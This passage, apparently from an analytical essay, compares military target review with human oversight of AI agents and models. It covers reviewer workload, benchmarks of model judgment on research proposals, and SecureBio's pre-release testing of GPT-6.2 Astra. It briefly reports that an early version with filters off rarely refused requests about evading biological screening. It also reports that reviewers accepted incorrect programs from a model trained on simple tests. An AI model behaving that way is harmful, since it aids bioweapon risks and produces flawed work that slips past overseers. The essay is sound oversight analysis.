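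If nobody states a threshold, reviewers have to guess it from what their leaders say. Their leaders sent very different messages in 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians*. On 2 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised that there would be "No stupid rules of engagement" in Iran. In a memo on 26 May, Cooper told the forces under him that protecting civilians was part of how they plan and fight, and that they must exercise judgment in "Every target nomination. Every strike. Every engagement." His spokesman called the memo a general reminder, one of many.

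An analyst who wanted to delay a strike could cite Cooper's memo. But the memo places the duty on people at every level, much like the instruction that failed to close the gap in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams. The published extracts do not name anyone who must hold a doubtful target. Neither man gave figures on how often reviewers had objected, so it is impossible to say whether either man's words had any effect.

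### Judging AI-written code and research

People who review AI-written software face a similar problem of volume. At a House hearing on AI security, a lawmaker said that AI was writing software faster than human reviewers could check it, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. The quoted remark includes no figures, but extra volume would make an existing problem worse. In a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, people with ten minutes per program accepted almost half of the incorrect programs written by a model trained on simple tests. At ten minutes each, a reviewer could check 48 programs in eight hours. If AI agents wrote 480 a day, a company would need ten reviewers, or a single reviewer would have only one minute per program.

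Research proposals are harder to judge because nobody can run a quick test to see which of two is better. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), four experienced AI safety researchers scored each set of model-written proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, the two pairs' preferences matched 53 percent of the time. Afterwards, they matched 68 percent of the time among judgments in which the researchers felt strongly confident. Some of the original disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, a mistake that colleagues can correct only if they have time to talk.

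Baig and colleagues then kept 92 comparisons in which the scores clearly differed, and estimated that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77 percent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. The margin of error was about 10 points either way. Nearly all the models scored close to chance, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, even though both were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. On these results, a laboratory short of human reviewers could not safely rely on a model for this job.

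A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. If so, the test may be a poor measure of their best judgment, but it would still be a fair guide to how reviewers perform when they have a long queue. The benchmark also measures agreement between people, and the proposals they prefer may not be the better ones.

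Reviewers in a hurry may also rely too much on how well a proposal is written. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had experts rate AI proposals and papers that researchers later published, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human ones in presentation and fell furthest behind in their expected chance of success. An approver who reads only a fluent summary of a target folder runs a similar risk.

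### How far the lessons apply to laboratories

Laboratories can repeat a case under different conditions. Srinivasan and colleagues could run the same task again with a safety lead and see what changed, but nobody can rerun the first day of a war with a different team of reviewers. Laboratories can also test their judges before relying on them, and postpone releasing a model that fails its tests. But if a commander postpones a strike on a missile launcher, the launcher may fire or drive away.

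OpenAI corrected a fault in GPT-6.2 Astra before releasing it. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio received access to the model on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the external safety filters turned off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

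The timetable was still tight. SecureBio delivered its final report on Friday 13 November, and OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday. If SecureBio had reported a serious problem, OpenAI would have had one full working day to fix it or postpone the release.

Competition makes postponing harder. The LessWrong user DW11 (2026) noted in *DW11's Shortform* that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI laboratories had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist but no chief executives. Their request suggests that many of them don't expect companies to slow down enough on their own, although it does not show how often deadlines have cut reviews short.

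Some military decisions can wait. A commander can often delay an attack on a fixed building by a day, and US staff had years to correct the record for the school in Minab. A command can also test its reviewers on old nominations between wars. But a company that has released an AI agent can't study each of the agent's actions at leisure. An employee whom the agent asks to approve hundreds of actions a day is in much the same position as an approver in dynamic targeting.

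The lessons from target review about time and volume therefore apply more directly to people who approve the actions of working agents than to people who test a model before release. The problem of authority affects both groups. An outside tester who finds a serious flaw a few days before release can only report it, so someone inside the company must have the power to postpone the launch and be willing to use it.
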